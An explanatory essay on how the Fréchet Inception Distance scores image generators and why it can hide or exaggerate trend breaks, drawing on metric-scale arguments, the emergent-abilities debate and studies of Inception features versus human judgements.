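# Why FID and similar image metrics can hide or exaggerate breaks in the progress of image generation

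## How FID scores a set of generated images

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a set of computer-generated images is from a set of real ones, and a lower score is better. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), a paper mainly about learning rates, and it became the standard score for image generators. Anyone who asks whether image generation advanced steadily or in a leap is therefore likely to look at a plot of FID.

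### GANs, diffusion models and guidance

A GAN (generative adversarial network) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) describes a well-known failure called collapse, in which the generator comes to produce the same image whatever the random input.

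A diffusion model trains without such an opponent. It receives real images with random noise added and learns to estimate the original images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over 50 or more steps.

Diffusion models usually run with guidance, a sampling setting that pushes the image closer to the prompt or class. In the common version, classifier-free guidance, the network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without it. The sampler then uses

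$$\text{unprompted} + w\,(\text{prompted} - \text{unprompted}),$$

where $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w = 1$ this is just the prompted prediction. At higher values the sampler overshoots it, and the images fit the prompt more plainly but resemble one another more. *What FID Hides* (2026) describes the setting as a standard control of the trade-off between fidelity and diversity. One trained model can thus produce quite different image sets, with different FIDs, depending on a number that someone chooses after training.

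GANs gave way to diffusion models over 2021 and 2022, and the change shows in the systems that new papers used for comparison. OpenAI presented DALL-E, which makes images from free text, in January 2021, and the paper followed in February. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) compared it with three earlier GANs, AttnGAN, DM-GAN and DF-GAN. DALL-E itself was a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, rather than a GAN or a diffusion model. It generated each image as a sequence of 1,024 tokens. GLIDE, a diffusion model with classifier-free guidance, came out in December 2021, and *Make-A-Scene* (2022) credits it with "vastly improved results" over DALL-E. In May 2022, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) compared Google's diffusion model Imagen with four other systems in a side-by-side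 test by human raters. Three of the four (DALL-E 2, GLIDE and Latent Diffusion) were diffusion models.

### Why the score compares sets

Many different pictures can fit the same class label or caption. Any number of photographs could show a red bus in the rain, so comparing a generated bus pixel by pixel with one real photograph would show very little. *Make-A-Scene* gives this as the reason metrics have to compare distributions of images. Variety can also only be judged across a set, because a collapsed generator that always returns the same flawless portrait would pass any inspection of one image at a time.

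Other ways of evaluating image models had their own weaknesses. Statisticians would normally measure how much probability a model assigns to real data it was not trained on. Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, points out that a model can score well on this measure and still produce poor images, or score badly and produce good ones. People can judge image quality directly by looking, but Borji considers this method poor at assessing diversity, subject to reviewers' biases and hard to replicate.

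Salimans and colleagues ran into the last problem when they asked paid online workers to separate real from generated images. Half the images were real photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs, and half were generated to imitate them. The workers sorted 78.7% correctly, whereas the researchers managed more than 95%. Results also changed drastically once workers received feedback on their mistakes. Because the score depends so much on the judges' training and motivation, it is an unreliable basis for comparing models across papers.

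### From the Inception Score to FID

Their automatic substitute was the Inception Score. It uses an image classifier called Inception, whose third version Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, had built for a quite different job: sorting photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The right class is among Inception-v3's top five guesses about 94% of the time. Salimans and colleagues reasoned that a good generated image should contain something the classifier can identify with confidence, and that a good set should spread over many classes. They combined the two demands in one formula:

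$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x$ is a generated image, $p(y\mid x)$ is the classifier's list of class probabilities for that image, and $p(y)$ is the average of those lists over all generated images. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ denotes the average over images. A generator that produces unmistakable examples of ten classes in equal numbers scores 10, while one that produces only a single class scores 1, however good the pictures are. With 1,000 classes, the maximum score is 1,000.

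Some evidence suggested that the score tracked appearance. When Salimans and colleagues kept only the top 1% of samples by Inception Score, the workers' accuracy dropped from 78.7% to 71.4%, so these samples were somewhat harder to tell from real photographs. They also warned that the score was only a rough guide for models trained by some other criterion, because optimising it directly would lead to adversarial examples, images that score well because of quirks in the classifier.

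However, the formula does not use real images. Borji notes that a model that memorises one picture per ImageNet class gets a high Inception Score, even though it has no variety within a class. Heusel and colleagues tried to fix this by comparing generated images with real ones.

Heusel and colleagues started from the fact that two distributions are the same when every function in a sufficiently rich family has the same average under both. Polynomials form such a family, and the simplest of them give the mean and the covariance. Heusel and colleagues used only these two "for practical reasons", and computed them on features from inside the Inception network because raw pixel values carry little information about what a picture shows. They then treated the features as Gaussian (bell-shaped), because this adds the least further assumption beyond the mean and covariance.

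The last step was to measure the distance between two Gaussians. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the measure FID uses to a 1957 paper by the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet on the distance between two probability laws. The measure, also known as the Wasserstein-2 distance, is based on pairing each draw from one distribution with a draw from the other in whatever way makes the average squared gap smallest.

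### The computation

1. Resize every image, real and generated, to 299×299 pixels, the input size of Inception-v3.
2. Run each image through the network as far as the last pooling layer. Just before this layer the network holds an 8×8 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell. Pooling averages over the grid and leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole image: its Inception features. The final layer, which would turn them into 1,000 class scores, plays no part.
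3. For each of the two sets, compute the mean of every feature and the covariance matrix. This is a table of 2,048 by 2,048 entries, with each feature's variance on the diagonal and, elsewhere, a measure of how each pair of features varies together.
4. Put the two means and the two covariance matrices into the formula.

With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated, the formula is

$$\text{FID} = \|m_r - m_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_r + C_g - 2\,(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

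The vectors $m_r$ and $m_g$ hold the 2,048 feature means, and $C_r$ and $C_g$ are the covariance matrices. The term $\|m_r - m_g\|^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between the means. $(C_r C_g)^{1/2}$ is the matrix that gives $C_r C_g$ when multiplied by itself. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. FID is the square of the Fréchet distance.

With a single feature, all of this shrinks to school arithmetic. Each covariance matrix becomes one variance, the square of a standard deviation $s$, and the trace term becomes $s_r^2 + s_g^2 - 2 s_r s_g$, which is $(s_r - s_g)^2$. So

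$$\text{FID} = (m_r - m_g)^2 + (s_r - s_g)^2.$$

If the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the real images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on the generated images, FID is $(1 - 0)^2 + (2 - 1)^2 = 2$. Pairing each real value $x$ with the generated value $1 + 2x$ gives the same answer, because the gap is then $1 + x$ and the average of its square is 2. Because the terms are squared, a gap of 2 between the means would contribute 4 instead of 1.

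If the 2,048 features varied independently, FID would be the sum of 2,048 such terms, and a score of 20 would average about 0.01 per feature. In practice features vary together, and the formula accounts for this. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both sets. Their correlation is 0.6 in the real images, as might happen if one responded to fur and the other to whiskers, and zero in the generated images. FID for these two features is about 0.21, even though their means and standard deviations match.

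Heusel and colleagues computed the statistics for real images from the whole training set and those for generated images from a sample of 50,000. The number of images and the resizing method both affect FID, so scores from different set-ups may not be comparable.

### The evidence that FID tracks damage

To show that the new score behaved sensibly, Heusel and colleagues degraded CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, in six ways, each at three increasing levels. They added random noise, blurred the images, covered parts of them with black rectangles, twisted them into swirls, and turned 10%, 20% or 30% of the pixels black or white. In the sixth test, they replaced a quarter, half or three quarters of the faces with ImageNet pictures. FID rose at every step in all six tests, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or even moved the wrong way.

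They also printed sheets of generated faces with FIDs of 500, 300, 133, 100, 45, 13 and 3, so that readers could check the scale by eye. The tests are decent evidence that FID puts different amounts of the same damage in the right order, at least for faces and for fairly crude damage. They are much weaker evidence about how much image quality changes with a given change in FID. They don't establish that a fall from 45 to 13 is a larger improvement than one from 13 to 3, or that a one-point rise caused by blur looks as bad as a one-point rise caused by noise. The tests used no ratings from human judges.

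FID still became popular. Borji attributes this to its consistency with human inspection and its sensitivity to small changes such as slight blurring. Borji adds that, unlike the Inception Score, FID can detect a loss of variety within a class.

### The COCO protocol

For models that generate images from text, the usual reference set comes from MS-COCO (Common Objects in Context). *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) explains that the collectors searched Flickr for pairs of objects from 80 categories, to find photographs of several objects in their natural surroundings. Paid online workers wrote five captions for each of the 82,783 training images and 40,504 validation images. They had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, without using proper names or guessing what had happened before or would happen next. The resulting captions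 are literal and plain, such as "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building."

Earlier text-to-image systems had trained on COCO itself. Ramesh and colleagues instead tested DALL-E zero-shot, meaning that it had trained on 250 million image–text pairs from the internet and on none of COCO's captions. About 21% of the COCO validation images were in the training data, without their captions, but leaving them out of the reference set made no significant difference to FID. The team used 30,000 captions sampled from the validation set, and *Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models* (2023) calls 30,000 random validation captions the standard evaluation.

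Hsu, Wang and Schwing (2026) describe their full FID procedure in *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion*. They draw 30,000 validation images at random with a fixed seed, pick one caption for each, and generate one 256×256 image per caption. They then resize and crop the validation images to the same size and compute FID between the two sets. The captions guide the generator but are not part of the FID formula.

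Details vary from paper to paper. In one set-up, *FisherDistill* (2026) also uses 30,000 captions, but generates 512×512 images and compares them with all 40,504 validation photographs. Hsu and colleagues argue that testing on COCO favours models whose training data resemble COCO. Most of their training captions came from a set that averages 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per caption, against 17 in COCO, and part of their image data was stylised art, whereas COCO is mostly photographs. They expect that both differences raised their FID.

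### FID in 2026

FID is still in routine use nine years after it was introduced. The first result in Hsu and colleagues' abstract is an FID of 2.08 on ImageNet, the lowest among the models under 250 million parameters that they compare. In *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching*, Saied and Fleuret (2026) also state their main result as a drop in FID, from 28.0 to an estimated 12.2, and they generated 50,000 images for each setting they tried in search of the best one. In medical imaging, *M3-Score* (2026) describes FID and the related Kernel Inception Distance as the most widely used metrics for generative image models. Even *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026), which argues for a different measure, calls FID arguably the most popular metric of the last decade. Convenience must be a large part of the reason. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) notes that automated metrics are often indispensable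 where large studies with human judges are impractical.

Papers on text-to-image models now report more metrics alongside FID. Hsu and colleagues give their text-to-image result in the abstract as a score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, and report zero-shot COCO FID in an appendix. *FisherDistill* reports FID along with a measure of how well images match their captions and several scores that stand in for human preference.

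## When a jump in a score is a jump in ability

A trend break is progress well beyond what people would have expected from the earlier trend. It can be a single jump or a lasting change of pace. To decide whether a fall in FID is a trend break, we need a unit for the size of jumps and some reason to think that ability improved along with the score.

### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden advances to judge how likely one is in AI. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its worked example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

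A jump of 10 to 100 years of progress counts as moderate, and one of 100 years or more as large. AI Impacts calls a jump robust only if a researcher also judges it a clear departure from an established trend. When the earlier points are few or scattered, a new point off the trend line is not very surprising. For the same reason, AI Impacts doesn't assess a point with fewer than two predecessors. It also treats a measure's first step up from zero separately because this method would count the step as infinitely many years of progress, as its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains.

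The ten-year threshold suits ships and bridges better than image generators. FID was four years old in 2021, so a jump that year would have had to be more than twice as large as all earlier progress on FID to count as moderate. A break could matter a good deal in this field and still fall far short of ten years of progress. Measuring jumps in years of progress is therefore more useful here than labels such as "moderate".

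A search for jumps alone can miss a change of pace. Among the 38 trends in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the land speed record had no jump of more than ten years relative to a straight line through all the records, but its growth rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time jet-propelled cars arrived. The flight airspeed record had both a jump and a change of pace. A 1956 flight by the Fairey Delta 2, a jet aircraft, was 19 years ahead of the trend, and the record's average growth rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour per year.

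AI Impacts switches to a new, faster trend line only at the third data point, after two surprising advances in a row. One good year could be a jump, the start of a faster trend, or luck, and results from later years are needed to tell which.

### Five premises

Suppose the best FID falls much further in one year than in any year before, and someone concludes that image generators suddenly became much better. That conclusion depends on five premises. If any of them is false, the score may exaggerate a break by jumping further than ability does, or hide one by not jumping when ability does.

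1. The score follows quality across different kinds of model. GANs and diffusion models make different mistakes, and a classifier's features may react more strongly to one sort than to the other. If they overreact to the flaws of GANs, FID exaggerates the gain from switching to diffusion. If they overreact to the flaws of diffusion models, FID hides part of the gain.

2. The procedure stayed the same. A team that tries twenty guidance scales and reports the lowest FID will beat an equally good team that chose its scale by eye. The comparison exaggerates progress if only the newer team did this, and hides some if only the older one did.

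3. The score covers the ability in question. Since FID ignores captions, a model might learn to put the red cup to the left of the blue one while its FID barely moved. Conversely, a model trained on photographs like COCO's could gain a lot on COCO and very little elsewhere.

4. There is room left on the scale. FID can't go below zero, and even a fresh set of real photographs doesn't reach zero in practice, so a model with a very low score has little left to gain however good its successor is. On tests with a worst possible score, the opposite error can occur at the other end. If all the weak models score zero, their early progress leaves no trace, and the first model to score anything seems to come from nowhere.

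5. Equal steps on the scale mean something. If the last few points of FID are much harder to gain than the earlier ones, a plot of raw FID makes a late leap look like a slowdown. If they are easier, the same plot makes routine progress look like a leap.

Someone who argues that progress was steady because FID fell steadily needs the same five premises.

The history of technology gives some reason to take coverage seriously. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive. It found no clear progress in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, though it calls that evidence weak. Of its 16 trends for a single desirable feature of a product, such as the size of ships, 13 contained at least one jump of ten years or more, compared with two of the six trends that came closer to measuring a product's purpose. The difference is only suggestive,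 because six is a small number and AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. But it fits the idea that engineers can greatly improve one feature without improving the whole product as much.

Researchers who evaluate language models use the term "construct validity" for the question of coverage. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the problem to when evaluators moved from test sets that resembled the training data to tasks meant to isolate particular abilities.

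Most of these premises are factual claims about FID and how people use it. The premise about equal steps is partly arithmetic, and an invented example can show how much depends on it.

### One series on five scales

In a made-up example, the best FID in four successive years is 32, 16, 8 and 2. The table shows the final year's progress as a multiple of the previous year's. The fourth row uses only the distance above 1.5, the assumed score for real images.

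| Scale | Step from 16 to 8 | Step from 8 to 2 | Years of progress in the final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 8 points | 6 points | 0.75 |
| Fréchet distance (square root of FID) | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.2 |
| Halvings of FID | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ratio of FID above a baseline of 1.5 | 14.5 to 6.5, a factor of 2.23 | 6.5 to 0.5, a factor of 13 | 3.2 |
| Reciprocal (1/FID) | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 6 |

The fourth row shows how many times one would have to repeat the previous year's improvement to get the final one, as in $\log 13 / \log 2.23 \approx 3.2$. Subtracting the year that actually passed puts the final model anywhere from three months behind schedule to five years ahead. If we use the average pace of both earlier years, as AI Impacts would, the range is wider, from 0.5 to 8 years of progress.

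There is a case for each of these scales. Papers report FID, but it's hard to see why the square of a distance should be the natural unit. Counting halvings makes sense if each advance removes a constant share of the remaining gap. The ratio above a baseline applies the same idea to the part of the gap that a generator could close. It is also the most fragile of the five, because the baseline has to be estimated. If the baseline is 1.9 instead of 1.5, the final year counts as 4.9 years of progress.

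A real case from image recognition shows the same pattern, though less strongly. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images in the ImageNet competition, where every team in the two previous years had mislabelled at least 25%. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by AI Impacts, equates this jump to 3 years of progress at the earlier rate when measured by the raw error rate, 4 by its logarithm and 6 by its reciprocal. AI Impacts thought the raw error rate was the least plausible choice, because cutting errors from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%. Two years of earlier data were too little to establish the shape of the trend, but the jump is under ten years on all three scales.

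Long records don't remove the problem. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships between 1637 and 1876 contains eleven jumps of 10 to 100 years if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one expects hyperbolic growth, which steepens faster than exponential growth.

Because FID cannot fall below zero, there is also a limit to how large a jump it can record. If the best FID is 10 and has been falling by 3 a year, a drop to zero would be only 3.3 years of linear progress, so no generator could register as a ten-year jump. In the invented series, FID stood at 8 after falling by 8, so even a perfect score in the final year would have been exactly one year of progress. Raw FID could not have shown an acceleration that year, so the apparent slight slowdown in the first row (0.75) does not rule one out. Ratios have no such limit, but close to the baseline they make small measurement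 errors look like years of progress.

### Sudden abilities in language models

The fullest argument about how scoring scales create jumps comes from research on language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Arithmetic was a prominent example. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

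*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that sudden jumps in language models' scores come from the way researchers mark the answers. Accuracy gives credit only when every token of an answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the tokens are independent, it gets a whole answer of $L$ tokens right with probability $p^L$. The expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$. For five-token answers, if $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while accuracy rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

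They checked this on four sizes of GPT-3, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy rose abruptly with model size, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by the number of token edits needed to correct them. With more test questions, the small models, which had seemed unable to do the tasks at all, scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

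Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in vision models, so in their last test they tried to produce the appearance of one. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of photographs rebuilt with an error below a fixed cut-off, larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This is good evidence that the choice of metric can produce a jump by itself. It doesn't show that every reported jump arose this way, and Schaeffer and colleagues said that language models might still have emergent abilities.

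One reply is that the harsh metric is often the right one. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, gives the example of an athlete in training whose jumps get steadily higher, but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Long chains of reasoning resemble the hurdle, because one wrong step can ruin the result. The smooth metric can also be a poor guide. Berti and colleagues note that if a model answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487, it is one token away from the right answer, 9724, but wrong by 7,000.

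Other replies found abrupt changes that remain under smooth metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) followed three models through training. On the MMLU benchmark's exam questions, all three did no better than guessing until their average error in predicting text fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve. The turning point remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability the models gave the correct answer. But accuracy climbed gradually after that point, so this is closer to a change of pace than a jump. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports abrupt switches in behaviour during training that also appear in the probabilities.

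Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained many copies of the same small model that differed only in their random seed, the source of the random numbers used in training. On an addition task, the copies fell into two groups, those that learned to handle longer numbers and those that didn't. The share of successes rose gradually with model size, but a plot with one copy per size could show a sudden leap. They found two groups again when they reset part of a real language model 80 times and retrained it, even under a continuous measure of error. This evidence comes from small or partly reset models, but it may well apply to image generators too, in which case some jumps in a history of scores with one training run per model may be due to luck.

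Smooth metrics don't guarantee predictable progress either. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on individual multiple-choice questions tracked the computing power used in training. On one science benchmark, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log-probability of the right answer. When they compared the right answer with the wrong options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring that comparison with a smooth metric did not restore the correlation.

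According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. The choice of metric seems to explain many, but not all, of the reported jumps.

FID has no cut-off, so the mechanism that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo described is unlikely to give it a false jump. The greater concern is that FID could hide a real jump, because the people who use image generators do have cut-offs. Suppose a prompt asks for five things and a model gets each one right with probability 0.5, then 0.7, then 0.9. By the same arithmetic as before, the share of fully correct images rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. A designer who needs the whole picture right would see a jump, while a measure of average realism might show nothing unusual. The designer's judgment and the score could both be accurate, because they concern different abilities.

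### Any measure needs some scale

One could object that whether image generation had a trend break depends only on the scale used to measure it. Every measure needs a scale, and the image experiment showed that choosing a different one can create or remove a jump.

The objection usually fails because there are reasons to prefer some scales to others. AI Impacts doubted the raw error rate in AlexNet's case because a scale with little or no room left for improvement is poor at detecting an acceleration, and that reason would have applied whatever AlexNet had scored. Several reasonable scales will normally remain, and a conclusion deserves more confidence the more of them it holds on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies a similar standard to language models, where a claim of emergence is stronger if it still holds after changing the metric, the prompt and the part of the test examined,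 and after checking the mechanism inside the model.

In the invented series, the final year brought less than ten years of progress on every scale in the table. It also brought more progress than the year before on every scale except raw FID, which could not have fallen far enough to show it. This is decent evidence that progress sped up, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain, because the final model is between 0.2 and 5 years ahead of schedule depending on which of the four remaining scales is used. Narrowing that range would require a scale whose steps have a fixed meaning, such as a rating built from human votes, where a given gap always corresponds to the same expected share of wins.

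## What the Inception network sees and misses

Comparing a GAN with a diffusion model by FID assumes that the Inception features respond about equally to the flaws of both. But Inception-v3 learned those features to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, not to measure flaws in generated images, and it could discard any information that didn't help with the sorting.

### What a classifier can ignore

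The network reduces an image from 268,203 numbers (299×299 pixels with three colour values each) to 2,048 at the last pooling layer. Most of the detail is lost, and the training task determines what stays. Telling a beagle from a basset hound takes information about ears, coat and build. The number of toes doesn't help, so the network isn't trained to register it, and a picture of a dog with six toes may produce nearly the same 2,048 numbers as a picture of a normal one. The two pictures would then have nearly the same effect on FID.

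*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) gives further reasons for doubt. Feature spaces that match people's sense of visual similarity use about six million numbers per image, partly because they record where each feature occurs. Inception's pooling step loses this information by averaging each feature over all positions. ImageNet classifiers also rely more on texture than on shape. Inception's 2,048 features are only one step from its class scores, each of which is a weighted sum of those features plus a constant. For snapshots of a GAN in training, FID computed on the class scores correlated almost perfectly with ordinary FID. FID therefore largely compares which ImageNet classes the two sets of images resemble, and how strongly.

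That may do little harm if the images show dogs or teapots. But ImageNet has no class for "person" or "face", and portraits are among the most popular subjects for testing image generators.

### Seat belts and bow ties

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues looked at portraits from StyleGAN2, a GAN from the chip company NVIDIA, trained on the face photographs of a collection called FFHQ. They wanted to know which parts of a picture FID is most sensitive to. Since FID exists only for sets, they computed the mean and covariance for 49,999 generated portraits, added one more, and calculated how FID would respond to small changes in the network's activity on that last image. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature $k$ in cell $(i,j)$ of the 8×8 grid that precedes pooling. The weight of feature $k$ is the average squared sensitivity of FID to those values,

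$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FID}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|^2,$$

and the importance of each cell is the sum of $\alpha_k A^k_{ij}$ over all features. Enlarged to the size of the image, the grid becomes a heatmap.

The bright regions of the heatmaps typically lay outside the face. They coincided with the object named by the classifier's top guess, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard, even though the heatmaps don't use that guess. On average over 50,000 portraits, FID was more sensitive to the rest of the picture than to the face. For generated cats, which do have ImageNet classes, the heatmaps were much better centred on the animal, although they also highlighted background objects such as washbasins.

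To check the method, the team added noise either to the half of the pixels that the heatmaps marked as important or to the other half. FID rose more in the first case. The heatmaps therefore seem to show where FID is sensitive, but they concern small changes to one image, so they don't imply that a generator could ruin every face without raising its FID. When Heusel and colleagues blurred and swirled whole sets of celebrity faces, FID rose at every step.

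### A better score from the same generator

If FID largely compares ImageNet classes, matching the classes of generated images to those of real ones should lower it without improving the pictures. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues first tested this by counting how often each class was the classifier's top prediction for 50,000 real portraits, then selecting generated portraits to match those counts. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70.

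A stronger version of the experiment started from 250,000 generated portraits. The team gave each image $i$, with features $f_i$, a weight $w_i$, so the mean of the generated set became $\sum_i w_i f_i / \sum_i w_i$. They weighted the covariance in the same way. They adjusted the weights to make FID as low as possible, then drew 50,000 portraits using the weights as probabilities. They also measured the Fréchet distance between the same sets of images with features from three other networks. ResNet-50 is another ImageNet classifier, SwAV learned from images without labels, and CLIP learned to match images with captions.

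| Features | Distance before | Distance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (FID) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37.0% |
| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.24 | −12.7% |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4.3% |

The drop in FID is equivalent to about 1.6 halvings, although the generator had not changed. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues remark that people would normally regard a 60% improvement as a major breakthrough and see it at once in the images, yet their sheets of random samples show no clear gain. Realistic portraits and visibly flawed ones occurred in roughly equal proportions among the images with the lowest weights and among those with the highest, so the procedure had not simply discarded the failures. On four other image collections (cats, cars, places and dogs), FID fell by 42% to 72%, while the CLIP distance fell by only 5% to 11%.

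Matching only a few of the classifier's top guesses for each image was enough to produce most of the drop in FID. FID fell much less when the matched classes came from the middle of the classifier's ranking.

Yang, Yang and colleagues repeated the simple class-matching test with twelve networks in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs*. The Inception distance fell by 5.7%, while the CLIP distance stayed the same. The distance under ConvNeXt, a newer classifier than Inception, also stayed about the same, so classifiers differ in how easily class-matching can lower their distances.

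These experiments are artificial, because no one publishes a generator whose output has been searched for the lowest FID. But they show that FID can fall further without a visible gain than it has in most real advances. This has also happened by accident in at least one clear case.

### When a GAN trains against an ImageNet classifier

In 2021, Projected GAN sped up training by building its discriminator on a network already trained to classify ImageNet images. The generator gets feedback on much the same features that FID measures, so it can improve its FID by reproducing the mix of ImageNet-like details in the training photographs, such as seat belts.

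Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained Projected FastGAN, a version of Projected GAN, on FFHQ and compared it with StyleGAN2 when the two had similar FID and variety. The portraits from Projected FastGAN contained many more distortions. In a preference study by Projected GAN's own designers, people had also found its faces worse than StyleGAN2's, despite its large gains in FID. When the distance was computed with CLIP features instead, StyleGAN2's was about 40% lower.

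FID can therefore exaggerate a break when a new kind of model shares features with the Inception network, because part of the model's improvement in FID then comes from its images looking more like ImageNet classes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that the same could happen when researchers use an ImageNet classifier to select training images or steer sampling.

### How people ranked the same models

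Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, found the opposite error, and on a larger scale. They generated images with 41 models: 13 trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on FFHQ and 8 on LSUN-Bedroom (photographs of bedrooms). More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses. In each trial, a participant saw one image and had to say whether it was real or generated. A model's score is the human error rate, so a higher rate means more realistic images, and pure guessing would give 50%.

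Diffusion models had significantly higher error rates than GANs on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and LSUN-Bedroom. There was no significant difference on FFHQ, but this is weak evidence because the FFHQ comparison included only one diffusion model. That model may also not have run as intended, since Stein and colleagues measured an FID of 8.11, compared with the published 4.98.

FID often gave a different order. Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between the human error rate and any common Inception-based metric, except on CIFAR-10's tiny images. The bedroom models show how large the disagreement can be. The table lists them from best to worst FID, alongside their Fréchet distance under a different network, DINOv2.

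| Model | Kind | FID | DINOv2 distance | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 1.79 | 548 | 15% |
| ADM | Diffusion | 2.20 | 60 | 39% |
| Projected GAN | GAN | 2.23 | 636 | 14% |
| StyleGAN | GAN | 2.65 | 240 | 22% |
| Unleashing Transformers | Transformer | 3.58 | 440 | 21% |
| iDDPM | Diffusion | 4.54 | 166 | 30% |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 5.18 | 230 | 27% |
| Consistency model | One-step relative of diffusion | 8.27 | 429 | 16% |

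Projected GAN has a better FID than iDDPM, an early diffusion model from OpenAI (2.23 against 4.54, where lower is better), but a much worse DINOv2 distance (636 against 166). People trying to tell generated images from real ones were wrong about 14% of the time with Projected GAN and 30% of the time with iDDPM, so iDDPM's images looked more realistic to them. A researcher who replaced the GAN with the diffusion model would still have recorded a setback on FID. FID also hides the improvement from Projected GAN to ADM, a later OpenAI diffusion model, because their scores are nearly the same even though ADM's human error rate is almost three times as high.

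### Could FID be right and the judges wrong?

The participants rated only realism, while FID also depends on variety. If diffusion models had achieved their realism by producing a narrower range of images, their worse FID scores would have been justified. Stein and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by measuring the variety of images within each class with the Vendi score. Differences in variety didn't explain the disagreement between FID and the participants' ratings. GigaGAN, for instance, was much further from the variety of real photographs than most of the diffusion models, but still had a better FID than most of them.

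They ruled out two further explanations. Participants' errors on real photographs did not suggest that they called unusual images fake, a habit that would have penalised the more varied models. A model could also look realistic by copying its training images, but the team found no pixel-for-pixel copies on the three larger collections, and fewer than 0.5% of the images from the leading ImageNet model closely resembled a training image.

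The choice of models is a weaker point in the study. Stein and colleagues deliberately included the models with the best published FIDs and used the settings that gave each its lowest FID. FIDs differ less within such a group than across the whole field, and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation, so FID might separate good models from poor ones better than these results suggest. But a narrow range wouldn't by itself explain why the errors so often disadvantage diffusion models.

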